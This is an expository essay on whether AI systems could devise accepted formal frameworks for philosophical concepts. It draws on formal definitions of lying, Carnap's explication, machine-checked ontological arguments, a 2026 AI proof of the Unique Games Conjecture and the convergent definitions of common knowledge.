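# Whether AI systems could produce new formal frameworks for philosophical questions and have them recognized

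## What it means to formalize a philosophical concept

Formalizing a concept means replacing a loosely understood word with a mathematical or logical definition exact enough to support proofs. Mathematicians and philosophers have done this for probability, computation and truth. Philosophers, economists and computer scientists did it for common knowledge, the situation in which everyone knows a fact, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. People proposed these definitions, and other people came to accept them. It is an open question whether an AI system could do the same for agency, value or deception, and how anyone could tell whether its definition captured the concept or something else under the same name.

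Lying makes a good small case, since everyone uses the word and no definition of it satisfies everyone. The Oxford English Dictionary has "to make a false statement with the intention to deceive", a wording that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) quotes and criticizes. Sakama, Caminada and Herzig (2014), in *A Formal Account of Dishonesty*, give an exact version. Let C(a, b, p) mean that person a communicates the sentence p to person b, B(a, p) that a believes p, and I(a, p) that a intends p to be true. Then a lies to b about p exactly when

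C(a, b, p) ∧ B(a, ¬p) ∧ I(a, B(b, p))

where ∧ stands for "and" and ¬ for "not". In words: a tells b that p, believes p to be false, and intends b to believe it.

The two definitions give different results for Jean-Paul Sartre's story *The Wall*. Fascist guards in the Spanish Civil War ask a prisoner, Pablo Ibbieta, where his comrade is hiding. Ibbieta thinks the man is with his cousins, so he sends the guards to the cemetery, and the comrade happens to be there. Ibbieta did not lie by the dictionary definition, because what he said was true, but he did lie by the formula. The definition most widely accepted among philosophers also counts his statement as a lie. Some philosophers, however, insist that a lie has to be false, and for them the formula has replaced the ordinary notion with a similar one.

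### Definitions and theorems

A formal framework is a set of definitions and axioms, stated in mathematics or logic, that people can use to pose questions about a concept and sometimes prove the answers. It requires more than one formula. Sakama and colleagues also supply a small formal language, rules for drawing inferences in it, and axioms. One axiom is that nobody believes a contradiction. Another is that whoever believes something also believes that they believe it.

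In this framework, one can prove, for example, that combining a lie with a sincere statement produces another lie. Suppose a lies to b about p and sincerely tells b that q, intending b to believe both. Then a has communicated "p and q", believes it is false because a believes p is false, and intends b to believe it because a intends b to believe each part. These are the three conditions in the definition of lying, so a has lied about "p and q". For instance, a job applicant who can type but cannot do technical writing, and who claims both skills, has lied in the combined claim but not about the typing.

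Anyone who accepts the axioms and the definition has to accept that result. A proof assistant such as Lean, which checks every step of a formal proof, could certify the result, but it can't certify that the three clauses correctly define lying. Sakama and colleagues describe a crime boss who knows that one of his men is an undercover FBI agent and tells him that there are no informants in the organization. The boss cannot intend the agent to believe this, because the agent knows it is false. He can only intend the agent to believe that the boss believes it. Under the definition, then, the boss has not lied. Many people would say the definition has missed something, even though no proof contains an error. Sakama and colleagues respond with a second definition in which the last clause becomes I(a, B(b, B(a, p))).

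One can still test a definition systematically. Heidenreich (2016), in *The formal-logical characterisation of lies, deception, and associated notions*, collected the conditions that most philosophers place on lying: a statement, an addressee, a speaker who believes the statement false, and an intention to deceive, which need not succeed. He then checked rival formulas against this list. A 2009 formula failed because it mentioned no addressee. Barry O'Neill's, from 2003, failed because its speaker intends only to seem sincere. The formula given above, which Sakama and co-authors published in 2010, was the first to pass.

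This tests faithfulness, or how well a formal definition matches the concept it should capture, and the test is only as good as the list. Heidenreich marks O'Neill down over the same intention that the crime boss has. A frightened witness may also give false testimony to avoid being killed, without intending anyone to believe it. Several philosophers call that a lie, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, but a definition that requires an intention to deceive excludes it.

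### Explication, and the charge of changing the subject

Rudolf Carnap, the German-born philosopher who did most to describe this kind of work, used the term "explication" for replacing a vague concept with an exact one that should serve the same purposes better. Brun (2015) prefers to call it conceptual re-engineering for theoretical purposes. Carnap set four criteria for explication, all matters of degree. His example of replacing "warmer", as a report of sensation, with "temperature" illustrates each.

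- Similarity: in most cases where one thing feels warmer than another, it has the higher temperature.
- Exactness: explicit rules involving thermometers fix how to apply the new concept.
- Fruitfulness: the new concept leads to new laws, theorems and explanations, as temperature does in the ideal gas law.
- Simplicity: the rules and the laws are no more complicated than they need to be.

An explication may be less similar to the original concept if it is more fruitful. For example, biologists stopped counting whales as fish, against common usage, because the narrower concept of fish was more useful for research. *Methodology*, a supplement to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Carnap, points out that a vague concept therefore has no single correct explication, only better and worse ones for a given purpose.

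The Oxford philosopher P. F. Strawson objected in 1963 that to offer scientific definitions to someone puzzled by an everyday concept is "not to solve the typical philosophical problem, but to change the subject". In *On Strawson's Critique of Explication as a Method in Philosophy*, Pinder (2018) reconstructs the argument with a plate that feels warm to Jessica and cold to Luke. Neither seems to be mistaken, and nothing can be both warm and cold, so the plate apparently has no warmth or coldness at all. Restating the puzzle in terms of temperature makes it disappear, because a thermometer can show who is wrong. But the restatement doesn't explain which step of the original argument was bad or why it looked good, so people stop asking the question about warmth without having answered it.

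Carnap replied that many philosophical puzzles are products of vague language, so nothing is lost when they disappear. He compared ordinary language to a pocketknife and a constructed language to a microtome, the instrument that cuts slices for the microscope. Nobody accuses a bacteriologist who uses a microtome of evading the problem of how to use a pocketknife. But the comparison is weak because, as the philosopher Patrick Maher observed in a rejoinder that Pinder endorses, the bacteriologist's problem was never about the pocketknife, whereas the person puzzled by warmth is asking about warmth.

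Carnap's work on confirmation is a better defence than his analogy. Carl Hempel had shown in 1945 that several assumptions about when evidence confirms a hypothesis, each plausible alone, together imply that every statement confirms every other. Carnap separated two notions of confirmation. Evidence E confirms a hypothesis H *absolutely* when P(H | E), the probability of H given E, exceeds some threshold. It confirms H *incrementally* when it raises the probability of H, so that P(H | E) > P(H). Some of Hempel's assumptions concern the absolute notion and others the incremental one, and the absurd conclusion comes from mixing them. This explains the original puzzle, including why each assumption looked right, as Strawson wanted. Strawson could answer that the informal remark "you are running two things together" solves the puzzle and the formulas only help. He may be right, but the Stanford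 Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Carnap himself had confused the two notions in parts of the first edition of his book, so the remark cannot have been obvious.

Pinder distinguishes between replacing a vague concept with an exact one and keeping both. Strawson's charge applies to replacement. If people keep both concepts, they can prove something about the exact one and then argue, from the similarity between the two, that the same probably holds of the vague one. This argument requires an account of where the two concepts agree and where they differ. If an AI system proposed a definition of deception and proved a hundred theorems about it without such an account, it would give readers little reason to believe anything new about deception.

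### Formalisms as simplified models

Carnap and Strawson both measure the new concept against the old. Timothy Williamson, a philosopher at Oxford, instead compares philosophy with model-building in science. *Model-Building as a Philosophical Method* (Williamson 2018) starts from the equations that biologists use for populations of foxes and rabbits. The equations ignore the vegetation and the hunters, and they treat the number of rabbits as if it could be 199.5, but they still explain why the two populations keep rising and falling out of step. Much of philosophy is about human beings, who are at least as complicated as foxes, so Williamson thinks philosophers should often look for a simplified model that explains something rather than a law without exceptions.

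On this view, a counterexample is not enough reason to abandon a formalism. Most models are "born refuted" because they contain assumptions that everyone knows to be false. In the framework of Sakama and colleagues, for example, a person who communicates a sentence also communicates everything that logically follows from it. This is absurd as a description of conversation, but it does not undermine most of their results.

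*The Ditmarsch Tale of Wonders* (van Ditmarsch 2011) makes a bolder simplification by leaving the intention to deceive out of its logic of lying. This fails as a definition because it counts jokes as lies, but it is useful for modeling how a lie changes what people believe. Suppose Anne has the number 2 and Bill has 3, and each knows only their own number and that the two are one apart. Anne says truthfully that she does not know Bill's number. Bill lies and says that he knows hers. Anne infers that he has 1, because with 3 he could not know hers, and she sincerely announces that she knows his number. From this Bill works out that she has 2, so his claim to know her number has become true. The logic accounts for each step without referring to intentions.

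Williamson also argues against relying on counterexamples. People misjudge cases, so if one counterexample is enough to discard a theory, one misjudged case can discard a true theory, and nobody goes back to check. Williamson (2025), in *Overfitting and Heuristics in Philosophy*, connects this fragility with overfitting, which in statistics means fitting a formula so closely to the data that it fits the errors too. The literature on lying may be an example. Van Ditmarsch, Hendriks and Verbrugge (2020), in *Editors' Review and Introduction*, list six definitions, from "you say something that is false" to one that involves what speaker and listener commonly believe. Each definition fixes a problem in the one before, but they remark that "every further precision presents a new trapdoor to fall through".

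A defender of a bad model could dismiss any counterexample as a result of the model's simplifications. Williamson holds that it takes a better model to displace one, and that the new model has to reproduce the old one's successes and handle some of its failures. This test gives less guidance when a formalism is the first proposed for a concept, as an AI system's novel framework would be, because there are no rivals to compare it with. Williamson still recommends using counterexamples alongside model-building where possible, because agreement between the two methods is stronger evidence than either alone.

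### Three questions, and the evidence that bears on them

Whether an AI system can produce a formal framework, whether the framework is any good, and whether people come to recognize it are separate questions. In 2009 Martin Caminada regarded the definition of lying as settled, but the formula he had in mind is the one Heidenreich rejected because it includes no listener. Astronomers' definition of "planet", which excludes Pluto, has official standing, but that alone does not make it good. A good framework might also go unread, particularly if readers distrust its source.

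*Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct* starts from Williamson's view that philosophy is a science much like the others. If its methods are not special and its progress comes from many small contributions, then AI systems that can automate the sciences should be able to automate philosophy too. The essay also presents a doubt from Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI and the nature of philosophy. Dai argues that people understand how science works far better than how philosophy works, and that the two look different, so it would be suspicious if the same AI methods succeeded equally at both. The essay considers Dai's position more likely. His doubt applies less to writing down axioms and deriving consequences, which is close to ordinary mathematics, than to judging whether the axioms are about the right thing.

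Four kinds of evidence bear on whether a framework is good, and some of them also bear on whether people will accept it. First, when people or methods independently arrive at equivalent definitions, as happened in the 1930s with the definitions of computability behind the Church–Turing thesis, this suggests that the definition reflects more than one author's taste. Second, theorems can show that a definition has the consequences people expect of the concept, or that only one definition, or none, meets a set of plausible demands. Third, if a definition survives determined attempts to find counterexamples, it is probably close to the ordinary concept, at least over the cases that people thought to try. Fourth, use by researchers who had no part in proposing a definition suggests that it is fruitful, though researchers also adopt definitions because they are convenient to compute with.

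## What AI systems have contributed to formal philosophy so far

In the best-documented cases, a person supplied the central concept and a machine worked out a consequence of it, sometimes one the person had missed for decades. A few programs have produced their own definitions, but in mathematics rather than philosophy.

### Programs that generated concepts

The computer scientist Douglas Lenat wrote the Automated Mathematician, or AM, in the 1970s. AM generated and modified short programs in the language Lisp, each standing for a concept. A program that checked whether two lists were equally long stood for numerical equality. A program that took two lists and produced a third, whose length was the product of theirs, stood for multiplication. Lenat supplied hundreds of rules of thumb, drawn from the experience of working mathematicians, for choosing which programs to extend.

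AM did define concepts, but mathematicians already had them, and a person had to recognize multiplication in a program about lists. Ritchie and Hanna (1984) found AM's techniques "somewhat obscure in spite of the impressive performance". They objected more broadly to a style of research in which people built impressive programs without clearly stating what theory the programs contained, which left others little to build on. This obscurity also makes it hard to assign credit, because without knowing what AM's rules of thumb contained, one can't say how much of the result Lenat had already put in.

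Simon Colton's later program HR, named after the mathematicians Hardy and Ramanujan, formed theories by searching for sequences of numbers. In an extension called HRL, several "student" programs drew inferences and passed the interesting ones to a "teacher" program, which could request changes to a conjecture. This kind of invention is easier in pure mathematics because a new kind of number has to be interesting but, unlike a definition of deception, doesn't have to match what people already mean by a word.

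### Theorem provers in metaphysics

Philosophers have mostly used automated provers on arguments that people had already written down. Anselm, an eleventh-century theologian, argued that the greatest conceivable thing must exist, since otherwise one could conceive of something greater. In 1991 Paul Oppenheimer and Edward Zalta put the argument into logic with three premises:

- There is a conceivable thing such that nothing conceivable is greater.
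- Of any two different things, one is greater than the other.
- If the greatest conceivable thing does not exist, then something conceivable is greater than it.

Twenty years later, Oppenheimer and Zalta's *A Computationally-Discovered Simplification of the Ontological Argument* (2011) reported that Prover9, a program that searches for proofs, had derived the conclusion from only the last of the three premises.

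The result depended on a translation error. Prover9's language has no expression for "the greatest conceivable thing", so the two philosophers had to paraphrase it, and their paraphrase used the same formula for two different claims. This made one step of the proof too easy. Pawel Garbacz noticed some of the problems in 2012. *A Computational Implementation of the Ontological Argument (Corrected)* (Oppenheimer and Zalta 2017) gave a more faithful translation, and with it Prover9 needs all three premises.

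The one-premise argument survived, however, because Oppenheimer and Zalta had rebuilt it by hand. Suppose the greatest conceivable thing does not exist. By the premise, something conceivable is greater than it. In their logic, a simple statement about "the F" can be true only if some conceivable thing is the F. So there is a greatest conceivable thing. By definition, nothing conceivable is greater than it, which is a contradiction. Prover9's proof was defective, but it was a useful hint, because they write that it showed them a connection they hadn't seen. The shorter argument is no more persuasive than the longer one, since anyone who doubts that there is a greatest conceivable thing now has to reject the one remaining premise.

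The logician Kurt Gödel wrote a different version of the ontological argument, in which a God-like being has every "positive" property. He defined a property Y as the essence of a thing x if Y entails all of x's properties. When Dana Scott transcribed Gödel's notes, he added that x must also have the property Y. Without this seemingly minor addition, Gödel's axioms contradict each other. According to *The Inconsistency in Gödel's Ontological Argument* (Benzmüller and Woltzenlogel Paleo, 2016), nobody noticed the contradiction from the early 1970s until 2013, when the prover LEO-II detected it automatically.

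The contradiction comes from a property that nothing can have, such as being different from oneself. Such a property entails every other property, because there can never be a counterexample, so Gödel's definition makes it an essence of everything. His other axioms imply that there could be a being with "necessary existence", which means that each of the being's essences must belong to something. Something would then have to be different from itself.

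LEO-II contributed by trying the property "different from itself". *Computer Science and Metaphysics* (Kirchner, Benzmüller and Zalta, 2019) describes this step as blind guessing, because the program substituted the property for a variable without deriving it from the surrounding formulas. The researchers then spent a long time understanding the output, and had to reconstruct the refutation in the proof assistant Isabelle before they could present it readably.

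This is a clear case of a machine finding a fault in a philosopher's definition, but one that logic alone can expose. Scott's repaired version is consistent, but it implies that whatever is true is necessarily true, as the philosopher Jordan Howard Sobel had pointed out and a prover quickly confirmed. One might take this as a refutation of the axioms or as an argument that there is no free will, and the prover can't settle which.

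C. Anthony Anderson and Melvin Fitting each changed the argument to avoid this consequence. Anderson weakened an axiom about positive properties and revised two definitions. Fitting restricted positive properties to those that the same individuals have in every possible world. Benzmüller and David Fuenmayor compared the two versions using ultrafilters, which are collections that contain exactly one of each property and its negation and meet some further conditions. They proved by computer that the positive properties form an ultrafilter in both versions when only properties of Fitting's restricted kind are considered, although the two repairs had looked quite different.

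Kirchner and colleagues suggest starting from ultrafilters instead and deriving some of the old axioms as theorems. This comes close to a new framework, but people chose the ultrafilters and the theorem provers checked what followed. In *Symbolic AI and Gödel's Ontological Argument*, Benzmüller also credits computers with helping to explore simplified variants of the argument, which he says theologians and philosophers now need to investigate.

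Zalta's theory of abstract objects was a formal framework before any machine was involved. It distinguishes two ways of having a property. The real detective Pinkerton *exemplifies* the property of being a detective, whereas Sherlock Holmes, an abstract object, only *encodes* it, because the novels attribute it to him. An axiom guarantees that for any condition on properties, there is an abstract object that encodes exactly the properties that meet it.

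Without restrictions, this axiom leads to a paradox that philosophers have known since 1978. Let K be the property of encoding some property that one does not exemplify, and let *a* be the abstract object that encodes only K. If *a* exemplifies K, then it encodes a property it does not exemplify. That property can only be K, so *a* does not exemplify K. If *a* does not exemplify K, then it encodes a property it does not exemplify, so it exemplifies K. Zalta had blocked the paradox with a grammatical rule against using formulas about encoding to name properties.

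Daniel Kirchner translated the theory into Isabelle for his master's thesis. He and his colleagues could not verify a basic rule of the theory for names of properties that contain a phrase of the form "the y such that...". *Mechanizing Principia Logico-Metaphysica in Functional Type Theory* (Kirchner, Benzmüller and Zalta, 2017) traces the problem to the grammatical rule, which ignored formulas inside such phrases. One could therefore still write down a property equivalent to K, and the old paradox came back.

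The revised theory allows these names but lets the paradoxical ones refer to nothing. It also has a new definition of what it takes for a term to refer to something. A machine check prompted this definition, though Zalta and his co-authors wrote it. *Many Logics, One Methodology* (2026) cites the episode as a notable result of treating a metaphysical theory as an object of formal study.

### A new construction for an old conjecture

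The AI proofs of 2026 contain much more invention. On October 6, OpenAI released several hundred mathematical results, 372 by the count of Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, and 337 by that of Weinberg (2026), in *Those OpenAI Math Results*. They included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which the computer scientist Subhash Khot had proposed. It concerns systems of equations of the form

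xᵢ − xⱼ = bᵢⱼ (mod p)

where "mod p" means that one counts as on a clock with p hours. Suppose that some choice of values satisfies 99% of the equations. The conjecture says that when p is a large enough constant, even finding a choice that satisfies 1% of them is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as any problem whose solutions are easy to check.

The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had worked on the conjecture since about 2009. In messages that Aaronson, her husband, published the next day, she wrote that the proof uses a "completely new bizarre code with a noise test". A code here is a redundant way of writing a proposed solution that lets a test detect a bad one by checking only a few places. She also found the paper "so horribly written that it's impossible to read it without AI help". When she asked OpenAI's model Astra what the construction was supposed to guarantee, it had to combine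 claims from all over the text.

By the end of the month the proof was much clearer. According to Aaronson's *Podcast about the Topic* (2026), Moshkovitz had studied it with Khot, other specialists and Astra, and was giving talks on it. She now called the new code "Hadamard with a noise test" and considered some parts of the proof, including a probability bound, interesting in their own right. The code may well have other uses. It is also good evidence that AI systems can do more than rearrange what they have read.

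But the code is not a new framework for an unsettled concept, because the conjecture was exact before the proof began. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on 'Unique Games' Proof* (2026) describes three computer scientists who rushed out a milestone result of their own after hearing rumors of the AI proof. They could race because everyone agreed on the exact statement of the conjecture. The code only has to make the proof work, which Lean can check, and doesn't have to capture what people already meant by a concept. An AI system could invent an equally strange structure to prove a hard theorem about Sakama and colleagues' definition of lying, but the crime boss who lies to the undercover agent would still be a problem for that definition.

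The two tasks are more alike when people can list in advance what they want from a concept. The AI system found an object that met stated requirements, and one could similarly ask for a definition of lying that meets the conditions Heidenreich collected, though the definition would be only as good as his list.

Pensatura, a prototype by Graham Clay and Caleb Ontiveros, is an attempt to apply AI directly to philosophy. In *Building AI That Can Do Philosophy Better Than Us*, Clay (2026) describes a system that coordinates many AI tasks to investigate sources, develop arguments and examine objections. It records each argument's premises and an explicit claim about how they support the conclusion, which later work can also challenge. It uses Lean to check formalized arguments. Its first subject is philosophical questions about AI research, such as how much authority a laboratory should give a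 system that helped design its own evaluations.

The prototype already processes about two billion tokens (roughly, pieces of words) a day, but neither this figure nor the Lean checks show whether its concepts are good. Clay asks philosophers to help work out what would count as success for such a system's philosophy.

### Whether AI systems could supply the concepts

In *AI for Philosophy* (2026), David Strohmaier, a philosopher and computer scientist at Cambridge, concedes that there are "no well-documented instances of AI systems solving philosophical problems", but he thinks AI will drive much of philosophical research because it can work at a larger scale than people can. A question in metaphysics may depend on semantics, epistemology and physics, and no person can follow all the connections. AI agents could formalize large numbers of published theories, try different formalizations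 and use tools to construct counterexamples. Strohmaier thinks existing systems are inventive enough for this, and he sees the best prospects in decision theory, formal epistemology and axiomatic metaphysics, where results can be verified.

The Prover9 episode is a reason for caution about this plan. Two specialists needed six years and an outside critic to translate one short argument correctly, and a proof assistant could not have detected that their translation was unfaithful. A system that formalizes thousands of theories will make many such mistakes. Strohmaier could reply that trying several formalizations of the same theory would expose some of them, since a result that appears in only one version is suspect. But this would not catch a misreading that all the versions share.

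Weinberg, who edits the philosophy site Daily Nous, gives a more modest reason for optimism. He observes that most "solutions" in philosophy are conditional, showing what follows if one accepts a particular theory, and he expects AI systems to be good at such reasoning. The provers' record supports this expectation, but someone still has to choose the theory.

Some of the sceptical evidence is out of date. In his prize-winning 2024 essay *The purpose of philosophical AI will be*, Noichl reports informal tests of GPT-4o, Claude Opus and other models from that year. The models struggled to apply a form of argument in an unfamiliar context and to stay consistent over a long argument, and they produced platitudes when several of them debated each other. AI systems have since produced long machine-checked proofs, so the point about consistency is now hard to defend for mathematics. Noichl warned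 against predicting what AI would never do, and added in a footnote that a newer model had already caught a misleading example in his draft.

He proposed using AI to map philosophy. In a pilot study, language models extracted 6,059 distinct positions from 1,025 articles on the philosophy of AI and recorded whether each author was for or against them. The map placed supporters and opponents of the same argument near each other but in separate clusters. A map like this could show an AI system or a person which concepts philosophers keep disagreeing about, but it does not supply better concepts.

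*How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence* (2026) summarizes a different objection, from the philosopher Matthieu Queloz, that truths about what one ought to do may not form a consistent, coherent whole. For example, honesty and kindness may both matter even though no principle settles conflicts between them. When the truths in a subject do form such a whole, a language model can fill gaps in its training data by inferring what must be true given the rest. If truths about what one ought to do do not form one, this method fails, and Queloz concludes that people cannot rely on such models when deciding what to do.

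If he is right about normative truth, humans face the same difficulty, because any set of axioms for value that never conflict would misdescribe value. The argument therefore counts more against formalizing value than against AI, and it is weaker for agency and deception, which are at least partly descriptive. *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence* instead attributes the failure to the architecture of AI systems, which it calls structurally indifferent to systematicity in every domain. That broader claim is hard to reconcile with the mathematical results of 2026.

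Ruthenis, in *Towards the Operationalization of Philosophy & Wisdom*, another prize essay from the same competition, bears most directly on new frameworks. Ruthenis describes philosophy as deriving new conceptual schemes, sets of concepts that let people study one part of the world separately from the rest. Chemistry became a science of its own once people had concepts such as molecules and reactions. Let L₁, L₂ and so on be detailed facts about a domain, and H a proposed set of higher-level concepts. H is a good scheme if, once one knows H, the details tell one almost nothing further about each other:

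P(Lᵢ | H, all the other L's) ≈ P(Lᵢ | H)

If the details are facts about individual trees, H is the general concept of a tree. For someone who has that concept, knowing the number of leaves on one tree doesn't help predict the number on another.

For Ruthenis, philosophical reasoning consists in finding H. Applying a known H does not count, though it can take great intelligence. Ruthenis argues that language models have absorbed a vast number of existing concepts but cannot derive new ones, so automating philosophy would require artificial general intelligence. The code in the Unique Games proof is evidence against the broad claim that models cannot derive new concepts, since it was a new abstraction that specialists found worth naming and studying. It does not refute the narrower claim that AI systems can't find the right concepts for a domain that nobody has yet formalized.

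Ruthenis's example of such a domain is agent foundations, a small field in which researchers try to define "agent" mathematically. They still disagree about whether to define agency by whether something maximizes some quantity or by its internal structure. If an AI system proposed a few variables that predicted the behavior of animals, companies and software agents equally well, then on this account people would have a reason to adopt a definition based on them, even if it departed from the ordinary use of "agent". The test is harder to apply to values because, as Ruthenis concedes, someone first has to decide which data to include, for example whether the preferences of violent criminals count toward a society's values.

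## Convergence: how three fields formalized common knowledge

Researchers still disagree about how to define agency, but philosophers, economists and computer scientists have largely shared a formal definition of common knowledge since the 1980s. They reached it while working on different problems and wrote it down in different ways.

An example that the philosopher Jane Heal published in 1978 illustrates the informal concept. Two people are having dinner when a loud quarrel starts at the next table, and they catch each other's eye. On another evening, one of them drops a piece of potato and hopes the other didn't notice. The other did, but politely pretends otherwise. Both diners know about both events, but only the quarrel is out in the open between them. Lederman's *Common Knowledge* (2017) calls this openness "public information" to distinguish it from the formal notion. Neither has much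 to do with the everyday phrase, as in "it's common knowledge that Dallas is in Texas".

A series of cases from the philosopher Daniel Greco suggests why the formal notion of common knowledge has infinitely many levels. A professor offers students $10 each if they all write down the same US state without conferring. If she first announces that she grew up in Maine, they can all safely write "Maine". If she instead whispers it to each student and adds that she is telling nobody else, everyone knows the fact but nobody can count on the others to write it. She could also whisper to each student that she is telling everyone, but that only this student knows she is telling everyone. Now everyone knows that everyone knows, but writing "Maine" still seems risky. The series can continue forever, so no finite number of levels seems to be enough. But Lederman points out that people do no better than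 chance at remembering reports with six nested attitudes, so the later cases may seem less open than the public announcement only because they are confusing.

### The definitions

David Lewis introduced the technical term in his book *Convention* (1969), which explains how people keep to a convention when each of them follows it because the others do. Vromen (2023), in *Reasoning with reasons*, gives Lewis's definition in full. A fact p is common knowledge in a population if some state of affairs A holds and meets three conditions:

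1. Everyone has reason to believe that A holds.
2. A indicates to everyone that everyone has reason to believe that A holds.
3. A indicates to everyone that p.

A "indicates" p to someone if having reason to believe that A holds would thereby give that person reason to believe p. Suppose the lights go out in a crowded room. Everyone has reason to believe that the room has gone dark, and the darkness is also a reason to think that everyone else has noticed. Lewis argued that the three conditions generate an endless series: everyone has reason to believe p, everyone has reason to believe that everyone has reason to believe p, and so on. Nobody has to think infinitely many thoughts, because the series consists of reasons to believe, not actual beliefs.

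Two other early definitions are less famous. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001), Morris Friedell gave the first mathematical analysis in a 1967 technical report, which he published in 1969. In 1972 the philosopher Stephen Schiffer used epistemic logic, the logic of statements about who knows what, to define common knowledge as an endless hierarchy of knowledge about knowledge.

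The game theorist Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, described the same hierarchy in words, but his formal definition replaced it with a short calculation. The definition starts with a set of possible states of the world. Each person's information divides these states into a partition, whose cells group together the states that the person cannot tell apart. The *meet* of several people's partitions is the finest partition whose cells are each made up of whole cells from every person's partition. To find the meet cell that contains a given state, one starts with that state, adds every state that somebody cannot tell apart from it, and repeats this for each added state until there is nothing left to add. An event is a set of states, and it is common knowledge at a given state exactly when it contains every state in that state's meet cell.

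Joseph Halpern and Yoram Moses needed the concept for networks of computers that share no memory and can only send each other messages. They presented their work in 1984 and published the full version as *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (1990). Let E(p) mean that everyone in the group knows p. They first define common knowledge, C(p), as the infinite conjunction of E(p), E(E(p)) and so on. They then show that in their standard models it satisfies

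C(p) ↔ E(p ∧ C(p))

A proposition p is common knowledge exactly when everyone knows both p and that p is common knowledge. Common knowledge is therefore a solution of the equation X = E(p ∧ X). Mathematicians call such a solution a fixed point, because putting X into the right-hand side gives X back. The equation can have several solutions, and common knowledge is the greatest, meaning the one that holds in the most states.

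### A worked example

Suppose someone picks a number from 1 to 5. A learns only which of the sets {1, 2}, {3, 4} and {5} contains it, and B learns only which of {1}, {2, 3}, {4} and {5} does. Both know how the clues work. The number is 1. Is it common knowledge that the number is at most 3?

One can apply the hierarchy level by level. A person knows an event at a state if their whole cell lies inside the event.

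| Statement | A knows it at | B knows it at | Both know it at |
|---|---|---|---|
| The number is at most 3 | 1, 2 | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2 |
| Both know that the number is at most 3 | 1, 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Both know that both know it | nowhere | 1 | nowhere |

When the number is 1, both people know the statement, and both know that they both know it. But the third level fails everywhere, so the statement is not common knowledge at 1. It fails at 1 because A thinks the number might be 2. If it were 2, B would think it might be 3, and if it were 3, A would think it might be 4, where the statement is false.

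Aumann's method follows the same chain without counting levels. A cannot tell 1 from 2, B cannot tell 2 from 3, and A cannot tell 3 from 4. B can recognize 4, so the chain stops there. The meet cell is {1, 2, 3, 4}, which is not a subset of {1, 2, 3}.

To find the fixed point, one can start with all five states as X and repeatedly apply the right-hand side of the equation. This gives {1, 2}, then {1}, then the empty set, which further applications leave unchanged. The greatest solution is therefore empty, so all three methods give the same result.

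"The number is at most 4", by contrast, is common knowledge at 1, 2, 3 and 4. Both people know it at those states, so both know that they know it there, and so on without end. The meet cell {1, 2, 3, 4} fits inside the event. The equation now has two solutions, {1, 2, 3, 4} and the empty set, so the definition has to specify the greatest one. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version of Lewis's definition within this framework, the meet cell can also serve as the state of affairs A.

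### Where the definitions coincide and where they part

The hierarchy, the meet and the greatest fixed point are equivalent if knowledge obeys a few standard rules. Under these rules, whatever a person knows is true, people know what they know and what they don't know, and they know a conjunction exactly when they know each part of it. Halpern and Moses picture the situations a network could be in as points, and join two points if some computer cannot tell them apart. A fact is common knowledge among all the computers if it holds at every point reachable from the current one along these links. The set of these reachable points is Aumann's meet cell.

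The equivalence depends most on the rule about conjunctions. The whole hierarchy is a fixed point only if everyone knows the whole hierarchy, not just each level separately. This follows if anyone who knows each of infinitely many statements also knows them all together. That is automatic with partitions, because a cell that lies inside each of many events also lies inside their overlap, but it is a substantial assumption about actual minds.

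In *Three views of common knowledge* (1988), the logician Jon Barwise compared the iterated hierarchy, the fixed point and a third approach, the shared environment. In the third, p is public if some situation guarantees both that p is true and that everyone knows about the situation. Lewis's definition belongs to the same family. Barwise concluded that no two of the three are equivalent, "contrary to accepted wisdom", and that the fixed point is the best analysis of the informal concept. Several later authors proved that the hierarchy and the fixed point are equivalent. Barwise and these authors can both be right, because the proofs rely on standard rules for knowledge, and Barwise held that the assumptions needed for equivalence are false of common knowledge. When Halpern and Moses moved to a wider class of models in which the standard rules can fail, they defined common knowledge by the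 fixed point instead of the hierarchy.

Lewis's definition differs more because it concerns reasons to believe, and people can have good reasons to believe something false. Lewis wrote in 1978 that the name "common knowledge" had been unfortunate, because nothing ensures that what it describes is knowledge or even true. The economists Robin Cubitt and Robert Sugden reconstructed his theory in *Common Knowledge, Salience and Convention* (2003) and argued that it cannot be reconciled with Aumann's.

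They also had to repair it. Lewis's three conditions do not produce the endless series by themselves. He needed a further step: if A indicates to me both p and that you have reason to believe A, then A indicates to me that you have reason to believe p. Lewis supported this by supposing that you and I share background information and standards of reasoning, but he did not prove it. Cubitt and Sugden derive it from two assumptions:

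- If A indicates something to me, I have reason to believe that A indicates the same thing to you.
- If A indicates to me that you have reason to believe A, and I have reason to believe that A indicates p to you, then A indicates to me that you have reason to believe p.

Applying these repeatedly gives every level of the series. But Vromen objects to how Cubitt and Sugden interpret reasons. On their account, someone has reason to believe whatever follows in a consistent system of reasoning that the person accepts, so nobody can have reasons for two contradictory claims, though people often do. For example, Richard Nixon was a Quaker, which was a reason to think he was a pacifist, and a Republican, which was a reason to think he was not. Vromen offers another reconstruction in which reasons are objects that one can reason about. The three equivalent definitions have been stable for decades,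 but philosophers are still working out how to formalize the one that gave the concept its name.

### What people proved with the definitions

Aumann used his definition to prove that two people with the same prior probabilities cannot "agree to disagree". If it is common knowledge what probability each now gives to some event, then those two probabilities are equal.

The proof takes a few lines. Let M be the meet cell containing the actual state. Because A's probability for the event is common knowledge, it has the same value, say q, in each of A's cells inside M. M is a union of A's cells, so the probability of the event given M is also q. M is also a union of B's cells, so by the same reasoning the probability given M equals B's value. Since A and B share a prior, they assign the same probability given M, so B's value is also q. Aumann remarked that the result was "mathematically trivial"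 once one had the right framework, which suggests that the difficult part was finding the definition.

The theorem requires the two people's opinions to be common knowledge. It is not enough for each to know the other's. Suppose a number from 1 to 4 is picked at random and is in fact 1. A is told only whether it is above 2, and B is told only whether it is 4. A then puts the probability that the number is 1 or 4 at 1/2, and B puts it at 1/3. Each can work out the other's answer, so they know that they disagree. But B thinks the number might be 3. If it were 3, A would think it might be 4, and if it were 4, B would be certain that it was 1 or 4. B's answer of 1/3 is therefore not common knowledge.

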